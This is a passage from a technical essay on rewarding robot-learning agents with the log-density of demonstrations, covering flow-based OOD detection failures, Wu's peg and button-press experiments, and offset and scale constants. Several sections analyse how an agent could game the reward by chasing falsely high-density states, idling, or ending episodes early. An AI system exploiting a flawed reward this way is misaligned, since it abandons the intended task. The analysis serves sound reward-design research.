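A case qualifies only if most detectors beat the flow and every one that does beats it by a clear margin. CIFAR-10 against SVHN qualifies easily, since Glow has an AUROC of about 0.06 there and other methods exceed 0.9. Kim and colleagues tried values of β from 8/13 to 12/13 and of γ from 0.3 to 0.6, and no tabular dataset qualified under any combination. On yeast, seven of the thirteen detectors beat the flow, but one did so by only 0.0002, and eight of the thirteen were below 0.5 themselves.

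Using the smallest gap is an odd choice, because a single detector that barely beats the flow is enough for the flow to pass. The choice doesn't change the result here, since no detector beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any dataset.

The bigger problem here is that the definition is relative to other methods, which suits someone choosing a detector. An agent rewarded with log-density benefits from a wrong ranking whether or not thirteen other methods would have made the same mistake. The plain AUROC is therefore more informative for a reward designer. Its mean of 0.858 implies that, given one anomaly and one normal row, the flow assigned the anomaly the higher density about one time in seven.

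### How much a low dimension helps

Kim and colleagues give two reasons why tables should be safer than images. One is dimension. Their argument starts from the split into divergence and entropy that explained the image results. Suppose that the model is perfect and that the coordinates are independent, with distribution p in the familiar data and q in the unfamiliar data. Then the familiar data's average log-density exceeds the unfamiliar data's by

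d · [KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)]

where d is the number of coordinates. If the bracket is negative, the unfamiliar data score higher, and the gap widens in proportion to d. For two round bell curves with centres μ_P and μ_Q and standard deviations σ_P and σ_Q, this happens when

‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² < d(σ_P² − σ_Q²)

So the unfamiliar data must be more tightly bunched than the familiar data, and not too far away.

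The number of dimensions affects the size of the gap but not its sign. In the earlier bell-curve example, halving the standard deviation raised the average log-density by 37.5 nats in 100 dimensions. The increase would be 1,152 nats in 3,072 dimensions and only 7.5 nats in 20 dimensions, about the size of a robot state. But with k = 1, a per-step bonus of 7.5 is still far more than the 1 per step that separates success from failure in the peg task.

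An experiment with compressed images points the same way. Kim and colleagues reduced each image to a smaller number of roughly independent components, trained RealNVP on those, and measured how well the log-density separated the training collection from SVHN:

| Trained on | 1,024 components | 512 | 256 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.231 | 0.292 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.084 | 0.116 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
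| CelebA | 0.121 | 0.178 | 0.275 | 0.471 |

The AUROC rises as the number of components falls, as the theory predicts. But with 30 components, about the size of a large robot state, all three values are still below 0.5, so a low dimension evidently isn't enough to prevent the failure.

### Correlated features

The other reason is that neighbouring pixels are correlated, so a flow can predict a pixel from those around it without learning what the picture shows. Tabular data usually has no such shortcut between columns. To measure this, Kim and colleagues estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension (roughly, how many numbers are needed to describe its variation) and divided it by the number of features. The ratio is 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and between 0.39 and 0.81 for the four tables they list as examples. Of the 28 datasets on which the flow did not rank in the top two, 82% had a ratio below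 0.5, but this is weak evidence without the corresponding share for the other 19.

They acknowledge that the datasets also differ in subject, kind of anomaly and difficulty, and that the findings may not extend to large tables with strong correlations, such as gene data. It is hard to tell whether the findings apply to robot states, which have few dimensions, like most tables, but can have strongly correlated readings.

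### Flows on data with a known density

The true density of real tabular data is unknown, so a low AUROC cannot fully establish whether the model is wrong. In *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior*, de Bruin (2024), at Delft University of Technology, avoided this problem by training plain coupling-layer flows on artificial data from Gaussian distributions with correlated coordinates in 10, 20, 50 and 100 dimensions. The exact density of these distributions is easy to compute, so de Bruin could compare the flow's log-density with the true one on nearly 300 test distributions.

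The flow's log-densities stayed close to the true ones when the data were stretched or shrunk around the same centre, but not when the data were shifted. In 20 dimensions, after a shift of only 0.25, the flow's log-densities were so far above the true ones that the two no longer overlapped. When the shifted data were also shrunk to three quarters of their original spread, their log-densities under the flow completely overlapped with those of the training data.

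De Bruin also built proper outliers, with a different mean and different correlations. Their true density was far below that of the training data, but the flow's density values for the outliers and the training data overlapped heavily, and in 100 dimensions the outliers scored slightly higher. De Bruin then tested detection by setting an upper and a lower cut-off that kept 97.5% of the training data. In 50 dimensions, cut-offs on the true density rejected 98% of the outliers on average. Cut-offs on the flow's density did much worse, especially when the outliers had a small spread. For a milder disturbance, a little noise with a slightly altered mean, cut-offs on the flow's density rejected 2% of the points, whereas cut-offs on the true density would have rejected 38%.

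The kinds of anomaly involved help explain why these results seem to conflict with those from the 47 datasets. In a separate test by Kim and colleagues, the flow's AUROC was at least 0.99 on each of four kinds of artificial anomaly. They made these anomalies by widening the spread of the normal data, moving its centre far away, scattering points evenly over the whole range, or breaking the correlations. None of the four was more tightly bunched than the normal data, which is the kind of anomaly that the theory predicts will cause trouble and on which de Bruin's flows did worst.

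Part of de Bruin's result may also come from details of one small architecture. Kim and colleagues saw such a dependence when they trained flows on artificial Gaussian distributions and tested them on others with the same spread but a different centre. The AUROC fell towards 0.5 as the dimension grew, starting at 50 dimensions in the harder cases. The decline disappeared when they replaced the ReLU-like activation functions with a hyperbolic tangent, and they did not see it in real data.

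Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of density models on the states of reinforcement-learning agents. The nearest work, *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025), instead presents a detector for both states the agent rarely saw in training and changes in how the environment responds, such as a change in friction. The detector learns to reconstruct the next state from the current one, and raises an alarm when every model in a small ensemble has a reconstruction error above a threshold set from the errors on ordinary runs. This guarantees a detection rate, but the ordinary runs all come from one finished policy. An agent that is still learning keeps changing its policy, so the threshold would no longer fit.

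### Average detection and search

In all these studies somebody else chooses the unfamiliar inputs, and the AUROC averages over them. A learning agent chooses its own, and it goes back to whichever ones paid best. As in the peg example, a per-step bonus with a negligible inner offset fails if the agent can hold a single state s*, reached as quickly as the goal, for which

k · [log p(s*) − log p(s_goal)] > r_goal − r*

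where r_goal and r* are the task rewards per step at the goal and at s*. The average log-density of unfamiliar states doesn't appear in this condition.

Suppose that 99.9% of unfamiliar states score below every demonstration and 0.1% score above all of them. The AUROC is then 0.999, which would count as excellent in any detection study. But if an arm visited 20,000 unfamiliar states at random, about as many steps as Wu and colleagues' real robot needed, it would still meet about 20 of the high-scoring ones. In practice successive states lie close together, so the arm might never meet any, or it might meet all 20 in one attempt, which can be enough for it to learn to seek them out.

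By the same reasoning, a poor detector can be harmless. It may overrate a huge number of states that the robot cannot reach. Very small regions are also hard to find by trial and error. The small high-density box from the first section has less than a billionth of the volume of the training region, so a clumsy arm would almost certainly miss it unless the density rose gradually around it and each step towards it earned more reward. Such a rise is plausible because flows are smooth functions, but that is a guess until someone measures it.

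### Joints, idling and few demonstrations

Some correlations between joint readings are physical. If the state lists both the joint angles and the gripper's position, the angles determine the position, and a model that gives high density to an impossible combination does no harm because the agent can never reach it. Other correlations are only habits of the demonstrator, who may always have moved the shoulder and elbow together. The agent can move them separately, so high density on those unfamiliar combinations could do harm.

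Suppose two such readings each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The true log-density is 0.5 nats below its peak when both readings are one unit above average, but 100 nats below when one is a unit above and the other a unit below. A model that did not capture the correlation would put both points 1 nat below its own peak, which is also the average it would give to demonstrations. The arm could then hold a pose far from any the demonstrator used and still earn the average reward for a demonstration.

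Standing still might also score higher than the demonstrations. Demonstrated joint speeds vary, often around an average near zero, whereas an idle arm's speeds are all exactly zero, which puts them near the centre of the distribution and raises log-density. If ten joint speeds follow independent bell curves centred on zero, an idle arm scores 5 nats more than the average demonstrated motion, even under a perfect model. This gain comes only from the speeds, and an arm idling in a strange pose would lose log-density on its joint angles.

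Small demonstration sets make the failure worse. Ten demonstrations of 40 steps supply 400 states but only ten independent attempts, so the model has about ten examples of each stage of the task. In a 20-dimensional state space, ten points always lie on a flat surface of at most nine dimensions. The likelihood of a Gaussian fitted to them can grow without limit as its width perpendicular to that surface shrinks toward zero. Added noise or another safeguard keeps the likelihood finite, but the density remains very high around the average of the ten points, which no demonstrator may have visited. For example, if half the demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into it.

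A few bad demonstrations seem to matter less. When Kim and colleagues raised the share of anomalies in the training data from 1% to 5%, AUROC fell by only two to four points on the three datasets they tried.

The direct test would be to train a density model on some of the demonstrations and then let an agent learn with the log-density as its only reward. The agent's log-density per step should be compared with that of the held-out demonstrations, and a separate measure, such as task success, should be used to check its behaviour. If the agent scored a higher log-density than the demonstrations while behaving wrongly, it would have exploited the model. Repeating the test with 5, 20 and 100 demonstrations, and with and without redundant coordinates, would show how much each factor matters. A null result would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that there is no high-density region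 away from the demonstrations or that this agent didn't find it. In simulation, a planner that searches directly for high density could help tell the two apart. A simpler check is to score every state an agent has already visited during ordinary training and look at the highest scores among states far from any demonstration, instead of the AUROC.

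## Shaping a robot's reward with the log-density of demonstrations

In the peg experiment of Wu and colleagues, an agent learns with the log-density of demonstrations as a shaping potential. *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning through Reward Shaping for Continuous Control* (Wu, 2020), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Toronto, describes the method at greater length. It also covers a task with much longer episodes, where the potential changed the agent's final behaviour, although in theory it should not.

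### The potential and the flow

The potential is

Φ(s, a) = k log(p(s, a) + b)

where p(s, a) is a normalizing flow's density for a state and an action taken together. Wu and colleagues write c and ε for the scale k and the inner offset b, and the survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) writes β and ε. The demonstrations can be very plain: a list of state–action pairs, without rewards and without a record of what happened next.

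The model is a *masked autoregressive flow*. Each layer describes coordinate i of (s, a) by a bell curve with mean μᵢ and standard deviation exp(αᵢ). A neural network computes both, and a mask zeroes some of its connections so that they depend only on earlier coordinates. A layer's volume term is minus the sum of its α's, so density is high wherever the flow predicts the coordinates with little spread. Wu stacked four layers and averaged the potentials of two flows initialized with different random weights.

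Maximum likelihood alone can concentrate nearly all the density in a narrow region along the demonstrations, which would leave an arm slightly off course without guidance. Wu therefore added a penalty, with weight η, on the size of the gradient of log p at the demonstrations. For example, if a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the demonstrations, a single bell curve fitted by maximum likelihood has the same standard deviation. Adding 0.01 times the squared gradient to the training loss increases it to 0.16.

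This penalty applies only at the demonstrations, so it doesn't limit the density elsewhere or directly correct falsely high density. It also doesn't stop the density from narrowing along a coordinate that never varies in the demonstrations. The gradient is zero at the top of a peak, so if every demonstration sits there, training can keep narrowing the peak without increasing the penalty.

Wu's appendix gives the learning rate, the layer sizes and the number of training epochs, but no values for the constants k, b or η. The text describes runs with several values of k and η, which Wu found by trial and error, but none that varied b, so we can't tell from these experiments how much the results depended on b.

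### The GAN alternative

Wu also built a potential from a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns noise into imitation state–action pairs, and the discriminator D learns to give real pairs a higher output than imitations. The potential is

Φ(s, a) = k(D(s, a) − D̄)

where D̄ is the discriminator's average output on the demonstrations. Subtracting it sets their average potential to zero. The thesis calls this constant b as well, but it has no logarithm around it and so works as an outer offset.

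D is not a density, so it does not have to integrate to 1. A second kind of gradient penalty keeps it smooth by pulling the size of its gradient towards 1 at random points on the lines between real and generated pairs. The penalty therefore covers some points away from the demonstrations, but only as far out as the generator's samples.

Wu and colleagues trained a real Franka arm with only the GAN potential. Its success is the strongest-looking result, but it isn't evidence that a log-density works on a real robot.

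### Potentials that depend on the action

The policy-invariance theorem from the first section covers potentials that depend on the state alone, whereas Φ(s, a) also depends on the action. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended shaping to this case. The added reward becomes

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The terms cancel along a path as before and leave −Φ(s₀, a₀). This remainder now depends on the first action, which the agent chooses. If Q* is the optimal value function of the original task and Q̃* that of the shaped one, then

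Q̃*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

An agent that simply picks the action with the highest Q̃* can therefore go wrong, and in a perverse direction. Suppose the demonstrated action is the better one, with Q* = −10 against −12 for an alternative, and has a potential of 5 against 0. The shaped values are −15 and −12, so the agent picks the alternative. It avoids the demonstrated action because the demonstrator liked it. The remedy is to add the potential back when choosing:

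π(s) = the action that maximizes Q̃(s, a) + Φ(s, a)

This restores −10 and −12, and with them the right choice.

The correction is easy to get wrong. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found an error in a published method called *dynamic potential-based advice*. This method learns an action-dependent potential during training from any reward an adviser specifies. Its inventors had argued that the agent can leave out the correction if Φ starts at zero. But Φ changes during training, and Behboudian and colleagues showed that bad advice can then permanently lead the agent to a suboptimal policy. When they added the missing term, good advice no longer sped up learning, likely because a potential that starts at zero gives the agent no initial guidance. Wu's flow differs because it finishes training before reinforcement learning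 begins.

### What changes in the critic and the actor

With continuous actions, an agent can't compare every action one by one. Wu used TD3, an algorithm that trains an *actor*, a network that outputs an action for each state, and two *critics*, networks that estimate Q. It takes the lower of the two critics' estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. Ordinarily a critic learns to match the target

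y = r + γ min(Q₁, Q₂)(s′, a′)

where a′ is the actor's choice in s′ plus a little noise, and Q₁ and Q₂ are slowly updated copies of the critics. With shaping, the target is

ỹ = r − Φ(s, a) + γ[min(Q̃₁, Q̃₂)(s′, a′) + Φ(s′, a′)]

and the actor learns to maximize Q̃(s, π(s)) + Φ(s, π(s)), as the correction requires.

If we write Q for Q̃ + Φ, moving Φ(s, a) to the other side of the second target gives exactly the first target, and the critic's error is the same in both versions. So a shaped TD3 agent is an ordinary TD3 agent whose critic is a fixed function Φ plus a trainable network. The equivalence between shaping and starting estimates holds even though the critics are neural networks, because Φ is added to the network's output and doesn't have to be represented by its starting weights.

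A new critic outputs values close to zero everywhere, so at first Φ makes up nearly all of the sum. The actor can change only the action in each state, so it moves towards the action to which the flow assigns the highest density together with that state. This is a form of imitation near the demonstrations, but in unfamiliar states the actor follows density gradients that depend entirely on the flow's extrapolation.

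After one round of updates the estimate for (s, a) becomes r + γΦ(s′, a′), and the agent starts to prefer actions that lead to states with a high potential. A state with falsely high density would attract it at this stage. Further rounds replace more of Φ with real rewards. If every update were exact, the share of Φ left after n rounds would be γⁿ. It takes about 45 rounds to remove 90% of the potential with γ = 0.95, which Wu used on the toy tasks, and about 230 with γ = 0.99, which Wu used on the long ones. (On the long tasks Wu also mixed in targets that look 30 steps ahead, which should shorten this considerably.)

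### Results on short tasks

Every task has the same kind of reward as the peg task, so the optimal policy is the fastest one. Wu ran each setting several times with different random *seeds*, so the runs differ only in their random numbers.

| Task | State and action coordinates | Steps per episode | Seeds | Demonstrations | Outcome with the flow potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-2D | 2 + 2 | 20 | 4 | Optimal | Optimal within 40,000 steps |
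| Peg insertion in a plane | 6 + 4 | 40 | 4 | Misleading | Optimal |
| Peg insertion | 6 + 4 | 40 | 4 | Slow | Optimal where it converged, unless k was too large |
| Pick and place | 25 + 4 | 40 | 4 | Slow | The same, but some seeds never converged |
| Button press | 9 + 4 | 150 | 8 | Optimal or slow | Suboptimal until k decayed |

In Reach-2D, a point has to move from (−0.8, −0.8) to within 0.05 of the origin, and the demonstration does it in seven steps. TD3 without demonstrations never learned the task in 80,000 steps. *Behavioural cloning*, which copies the demonstrator by supervised learning, solved it by itself. Starting TD3 from the cloned policy, without shaping, worked on only three of the four seeds.

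The planar peg task was a harder test because Wu made its demonstrations deliberately misleading. Some lift the peg much too high before inserting it. Others move away from the optimal route in a region that the route has to cross. The shaped agents still found the optimal route. A competing method that adds a cloning term to the actor's objective found it only when the term's weight was low enough, and Wu notes that finding the right weight requires trying several.

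On the full peg and pick-and-place tasks, the demonstrations came from hand-written controllers that completed the tasks too slowly. Plain TD3 failed on every seed, and pure cloning completed the tasks slowly. As before, the agents with the added cloning term learned fast but stayed close to the slow demonstrations when cloning dominated. When the reward dominated, they learned less reliably and failed on three of four seeds in one peg setting. Shaped agents generally learned more slowly than the agents with a cloning term, but the choice of k mostly affected whether they converged rather than what they converged to.

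The GAN version was less reliable. Some of its settings failed on some seeds of the peg task, and in one comparison by Wu and colleagues, it converged on four of five seeds.

These results support the view that slow demonstrations need not hold a shaped agent back. The evidence is limited to successful demonstrations, tasks that an optimal policy finishes within 15 steps, and four seeds per setting. Wu's report that a very large k spoiled the final policy weakens this support slightly, because according to the theory k should have no effect on that policy at any size.

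### The button press and the decay of k

Wu and colleagues describe their method as unbiased even when the demonstrations are poor, meaning that the potential does not shift the final policy towards the demonstrations. The thesis makes the same claim in its abstract but qualifies it in its last experiment.

In the button-press task, a simulated arm needs more than 40 steps to succeed. With slow demonstrations, the shaped agents did not reach the optimal policy. Even with optimal demonstrations, the quality of the final policy seemed to depend on settings such as k. To test whether the potential was responsible, Wu lowered k linearly to zero late in training. The policies improved significantly with both optimal and slow demonstrations, and Wu concluded that the potential had been biasing them.

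That is a good test because it compares runs with and without the decay over eight seeds each, but it covers only one task. Wu lists two other long tasks, closing a drawer and hammering, and shows no results for them.

The theorem still holds, but it describes the exact optimum of the shaped task, which a neural network only approximates. The trainable part of the critic has to learn Q* − Φ, so it must reproduce the detailed shape of the flow's log-density with the opposite sign. Any part of Φ that it fails to cancel stays in the sum, which the actor is trained to maximize. Suppose two actions differ by 10 in potential and the critic cancels 90% of the difference. The remaining 1 is a bonus for the action with the higher density under the flow. With 40 steps to go and γ = 0.99, wasting a step lowers the return by only 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, so the agent will take the slower action if it has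 the higher density. Halving k halves the remaining bonus to 0.5, and the agent then takes the faster action.

Wu does not offer this explanation, and nobody has measured the leftover. The explanation fits the finding that a very large k also spoiled the short tasks. It does not by itself explain why longer tasks suffer more, although a critic that covers more varied states probably cancels less. The time limit is a less likely cause, because the critic's target always includes the value of the next state.

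Even a perfect density of slow demonstrations would favour slow actions if the critic failed to cancel the potential. The improvement after decay therefore shows that the log-density influenced the final policy, but it is not evidence that the agent had found unfamiliar inputs with inflated values.

Behboudian and colleagues arrived at a similar remedy from a different direction. Their *policy invariant explicit shaping* leaves the reward alone and trains one value function Q on the true reward and another, Φ, on the advice. The agent picks the action that maximizes

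Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a)

as the follow-up *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the rule, with ξ falling from 1 to 0 on a fixed schedule. Q never contains the advice, so it has nothing to cancel. As Bahrpeyma notes, bad advice then can't keep the agent from an optimal policy in the end, provided the method's conditions hold.

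Both remedies make shaping less appealing because the designer has to choose a schedule, rather than just add a potential and leave it alone. According to the 2023 follow-up, a fixed schedule wastes training on bad advice and can drop good advice too soon. The trade still looks worthwhile for a density model with unknown faults, because a falsely high value no longer affects the reward once its weight reaches zero. But an agent that spends its early training in the wrong place may still never find the goal.

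### The plot of Φ against noise

Before any reinforcement learning, Wu checked each potential Φ by adding Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every coordinate of all demonstrated pairs (s, a) and averaging Φ over the results. Wu repeated this for increasing values of σ² and plotted the average against σ².

For both kinds of potential, the curve falls steeply and then flattens. Wu found that the width of the falling part strongly affects learning. If it is too narrow, the potential varies only very close to the demonstrations and is nearly as sparse as the task reward. If it is too wide, the slope is so gentle that errors in the critic mask it. Changing k and η adjusts the curve, and the curves for a given setting hardly varied across four seeds. This was enough to choose both constants in advance for the short tasks, but not for the long ones, because the final policy was so sensitive to them.

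The flat part deserves some suspicion. Take ten independent coordinates, as many as the peg task has, each following a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1. Noise with variance σ² lowers the average log-density by 500σ², which is a straight line that never levels off. In the flow potential, the inner offset probably causes the levelling, since Φ cannot fall below k log b. All inputs with a density well below b then get practically the same potential. The flat region thus shows where the offset has taken over, and says little about how well the flow itself behaves out there. (The GAN potential has no such floor, so its flat region must have another cause.)

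The plot rules out a density that rises in most directions away from the demonstrations, because the average would then rise too. It is poorly suited to detecting subtler failures, for two reasons.

First, an average hides rare peaks. If one noisy pair in a thousand landed on a spot 20 units above the floor, the average would rise by 0.02, too little to see on the plot. But a learning agent could exploit a single such spot if it could reach it.

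Second, the noise in Wu's plot makes the data more spread out, and density models are most reliable in that direction. The models described earlier gave too high a density to inputs that were less varied than their training data, such as plain images or tightly bunched points. When Kim and Yoon added noise to house numbers, the falsely high density disappeared. A more revealing plot would shrink the demonstrations towards their average. In the ten-coordinate example, halving their spread raises the average log-density by 3.75 even under a perfect model, but a much larger rise than expected would be a warning.

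### Whether the agents left the demonstrations

Part of Wu's argument for using a flow is that, because flows are trained by maximum likelihood on samples from a distribution, a trained flow will have "low density on data away from that distribution". The training objective does not ensure this, as the first section showed, and the image results cast doubt on it.

Reach-2D comes closest to a direct check, because its state space is small enough to draw. At a velocity of (1, 1), the fastest motion towards the target, the flow's potential is high along the straight line from the start to the target. At zero velocity, it is high near the target. Wu describes no stray peak in either plot. The second plot also slightly eases the concern about idling, since standing still gets a high potential mainly where the demonstrator stood still. But the plots show only two slices of a four-dimensional space,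 and they come from the smallest task, where the tabular and image experiments suggest trouble is least likely.

For the larger tasks, Wu reports only learning curves, which show each agent's return and whether it converged, but not the log-density of the states it visited. The agents that reached the optimal policy evidently did not stay in states with falsely high density, though they may have visited some during training. The runs that never converged could have failed because the agent chased a falsely high density or because it got no useful signal, and the curves look the same in both cases.

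Several features of the method would also have kept agents away from trouble, so the absence of an obvious disaster is little evidence about the flow. The log-density enters as a potential, which gives no reward for staying in place. For the complex tasks, Wu recommends starting the actor from a cloned policy, so that the arm begins close to the demonstrations, and continuing to train the actor on demonstrated states throughout. Averaging two flows halves the height above the floor of any peak that only one of them has. It doesn't lower a peak they share, and five Glows trained separately on CIFAR-10 shared their peaks. The inner offset removes nearly all of the gradient where density is very low, so in most remote states the actor has almost no gradient to follow.

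None of these would prevent an agent from exploiting a falsely high density within its reach, though they would make the agent less likely to run into it or stay there. The experiments appear to show no case of an agent exploiting the flow, but they also include no test that would have detected one. Wu could have gone a good way towards settling whether this happened, with little extra work, by computing the flow's log-density for every state in the stored experience of the failed runs.

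### A prior that becomes uniform on unfamiliar states

A recent method addresses the unfamiliar states by design. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *XQCfD*, start from a cloned policy π₀ and let reinforcement learning improve it. Their actor maximizes

E[Q(s, a)] − α KL(π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s))

The second term penalizes the new policy π for moving away from the cloned policy π₀. The divergence is the average of log π(a|s) − log π₀(a|s) over the actions the agent takes. The actor's objective therefore contains α log π₀(a|s), a log-density of demonstrated actions scaled by α. Unlike Wu's p(s, a), it measures only how likely the action is in a given state, not whether the state is familiar.

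This method has the same weakness as the flow. Palenicek and colleagues point out that an ordinary network's output is undefined outside its training data. In an unfamiliar state, π₀ may put a narrow bell curve around an arbitrary action. If that curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, an action 0.5 away from its centre has a log-density 12.5 lower than the centre, which lowers the agent's reward by 12.5α. The penalty then keeps the agent near a bad action in the states where it most needs to explore.

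π₀ is meant to follow the demonstrator on familiar states and become uniform elsewhere. A uniform density gives every action the same value, so the log-density term favours none of them, and the rest of the penalty rewards the policy for varying its actions.

To approximate this, the last layer of the *HetStat* policy network passes the learned features through random sine and cosine functions. Its output weights follow a Gaussian distribution instead of having fixed values, so the prediction has a mean and a variance. Far from the training data, the new features have little in common with those of any demonstrated state, so the mean returns to zero and the variance to its starting value. A final squashing function turns this Gaussian into a nearly uniform distribution over the allowed actions. In practice, the shift from learned predictions to this nearly uniform distribution is gradual.

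Palenicek and colleagues tested this on 11 simulated manipulation tasks with success-only rewards, using ten seeds each and mostly 200 expert demonstrations per task. In this setting, a new critic often quickly ruins a good cloned policy, and the agent then takes a long time to recover. Their agents showed little of this problem. On a can-pickup task, the strongest competitors needed about a million more steps to catch up. On two of the hardest tasks, only their method had any success, although on one of them, stacking three blocks, it improved the cloned policy by only 10%. The method had little or no lasting advantage where the cloned policy succeeded just 20–30% of the time.

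They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Replacing HetStat with a standard network clearly hurt performance on 6 of the 11 tasks. Removing the divergence penalty caused complete failure on 6 tasks, but making coffee was the only task that both changes hurt. If the uniform prior mainly served to make the penalty harmless in unfamiliar states, one would expect the prior and the penalty to matter on the same tasks more often.

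The benefit may also come from easier optimization. On the can task, HetStat improved the *condition number* of the actor's loss, which measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions, by a factor of about 100. That makes training easier whether or not the agent is in an unfamiliar state. The experiment measured task success and did not separate this effect from any benefit specific to unfamiliar states.

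The design also relies on the network's features, because the random functions receive the network's description of a state instead of the state itself. If the network describes an unfamiliar state in nearly the same way as a demonstrated one, the policy will be just as confident in an action there. Palenicek and colleagues acknowledge two further limits: they used only expert demonstrations, and they kept α fixed even though the best value depended on how good the cloned policy was.

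Still, the design handles a case that the inner offset cannot, in which the density model assigns a falsely high density to an unfamiliar input. Adding b flattens the potential only where the density is low, and a falsely high density is far above b, so the offset has almost no effect. HetStat aims to stop favoring some inputs over others when the features look unfamiliar, without relying on a density model to detect this.

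## What the scale and the offset constants do to the reward

Wu found the scale k by trial and error and described no runs with different values of the inner offset b. These two constants, and the outer offset m that some methods add, can change which behaviour earns an agent the most. An invented example with three states makes the changes easy to calculate. Suppose that a density model of demonstrations gives a log-density of −2 to a typical demonstrated state, −40 to a state far from every demonstration, and +1 to an unfamiliar state that it overrates. With k = 0.5, the per-step bonus k log(p + b) comes to:

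| Inner offset b | Demonstrated | Far away | Falsely high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −20.00 | +0.50 |
| e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00005) | −1.00 | −5.00 | +0.50 |
| 1 | +0.06 | 0.00 | +0.66 |

### The inner offset

With b = 0, the reward for a step in the far state is 19 lower than for a step in the demonstrated one. Success in the 40-step peg task adds at most 33 to the total reward compared with failure, so an arm that had to spend two steps in such a state to reach the hole would lose 38 and get a higher total by staying away. With b = e⁻¹⁰, the reward is only 4 lower per step, and a short crossing can increase the total.

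A small increase in log p raises the bonus by k · p/(p + b) times that increase. With b = e⁻¹⁰, the fraction p/(p + b) is 99.97% in the demonstrated state and practically zero in the far state. The bonus cannot fall below k log b, but it has no upper limit. If the model gave the overrated state a log-density of +100 instead of +1, the bonus would be 50 in all three rows.

A large b shrinks the differences in reward but makes the overrated state stand out more. With b = e⁻¹⁰, the demonstrated state's reward is 4 higher than the far state's, and the overrated state's is 1.5 higher than the demonstrated state's. With b = 1, these gaps are 0.06 and 0.59, so the overrated state's lead accounts for nearly all the variation that remains in the reward.

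When b is much larger than every density, log(p + b) is approximately log b + p/b, so the bonus is roughly a constant plus a multiple of the density. In the example, as b grows, the gap in bonus between the overrated and demonstrated states approaches 19 times the gap between the demonstrated and far states. A designer might raise b to avoid giving a robot huge penalties, notice that the bonus has become too weak, and raise k to compensate. The robot would then be rewarded almost entirely for reaching states with falsely high density.

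### The scale

If the log-density is the only reward, the scale k has no effect on the best policy. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that multiplying the whole reward by a positive number leaves the optimum of ordinary Q-learning unchanged. The scale matters when the objective also includes other terms.

Usually this is the task reward. Suppose that in the peg task the arm has a demonstrated log-density of −2 when the peg is in the hole, and that it can reach the overrated state just as quickly. Holding the peg in the hole earns 1 more per step from the task, while the overrated state earns 3k more from the bonus. Holding the peg in the hole therefore earns more in total only if k is below 1/3, so with k = 0.5 the arm should abandon the task.

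Raising b to 1 would also solve this, since it reduces the overrated state's advantage to 0.59, less than the task reward of 1, but lowering k preserves much more of the guidance. With k = 0.3 and b = e⁻¹⁰, the overrated state's advantage is 0.9, which is still less than the task reward, and the demonstrated state keeps an advantage of 2.4 over the far one. With k = 0.5 and b = 1, the demonstrated state's advantage is only 0.06.

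The other competitor is randomness. Some algorithms add α times the entropy of the agent's choices to its objective, so that it keeps trying different things. To see what k does then, suppose that the agent can jump to any state it likes, without having to obey the dynamics of a robot. It only has to choose a distribution q over states, and it maximizes

E_q[k log p(x)] + α H(q)

This objective equals a constant minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to a distribution proportional to p^(k/α), so the best q is that distribution. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/α). In this one-step problem, Q is k log p.

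With α = 1, the agent matches the demonstrations' density p only if k = 1. Otherwise it aims for a density proportional to p^k. If the demonstrations follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the agent's states is 1/√k times that of the demonstrations, so it is 41% larger with k = 0.5 and half as large with k = 4.

A large k also magnifies the model's errors. In the earlier 30-coordinate example, a model gave an unvisited box twice the density of the training region, though the box was half as wide in every coordinate. With k = 1, the agent would almost never go there because the box has so little volume. Each increase of k by 1 doubles the time spent in the box relative to the training region, and the two are equal at k = 30. Without an entropy term, the agent would always choose the box.

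The inner offset causes the opposite problem. The target becomes (p + b)^k, which never falls below b^k, however far the agent gets from the demonstrations. With k = 0.5 and b = e⁻¹⁰, a unit of volume in the far region has about 1/55 of the weight of a unit in the demonstrated region. But in ten coordinates, a region 1.5 times as wide in each has 58 times the volume, so an agent that could jump to any state would spend slightly more time in the far region than among the demonstrations. A real robot can't jump between states, so these proportions hold only roughly, if at all, but the direction of each effect should be the same.

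### Bonuses when the agent can end the episode

In a task of fixed length, adding an outer offset m to the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return. If the agent can end the episode early, the added amount depends on the policy, because the agent stops collecting the bonus when the episode ends and implicitly gets zero from then on.

In the example with b = 0 and γ = 0.99, staying in the demonstrated state forever has a return of −100 and ending the episode has a return of 0, so the agent should end it as soon as possible, even by failing. With b = 1, staying is worth +6.3, so the agent should finish only if finishing earns more than that. Changing b reverses the sign of the bonus even though the model, the scale and the state stay the same. An outer offset of m = 2 would reverse it too. With b at 1 or above, the bonus can never be negative, so an agent always gains something by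 prolonging the episode.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied this effect in *adversarial imitation learning*, where the reward comes from a discriminator D, a network trained alongside the agent to estimate the probability that a state–action pair came from the expert rather than the agent. Two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. The same argument about signs applies to both, although neither is a log-density of demonstrations.

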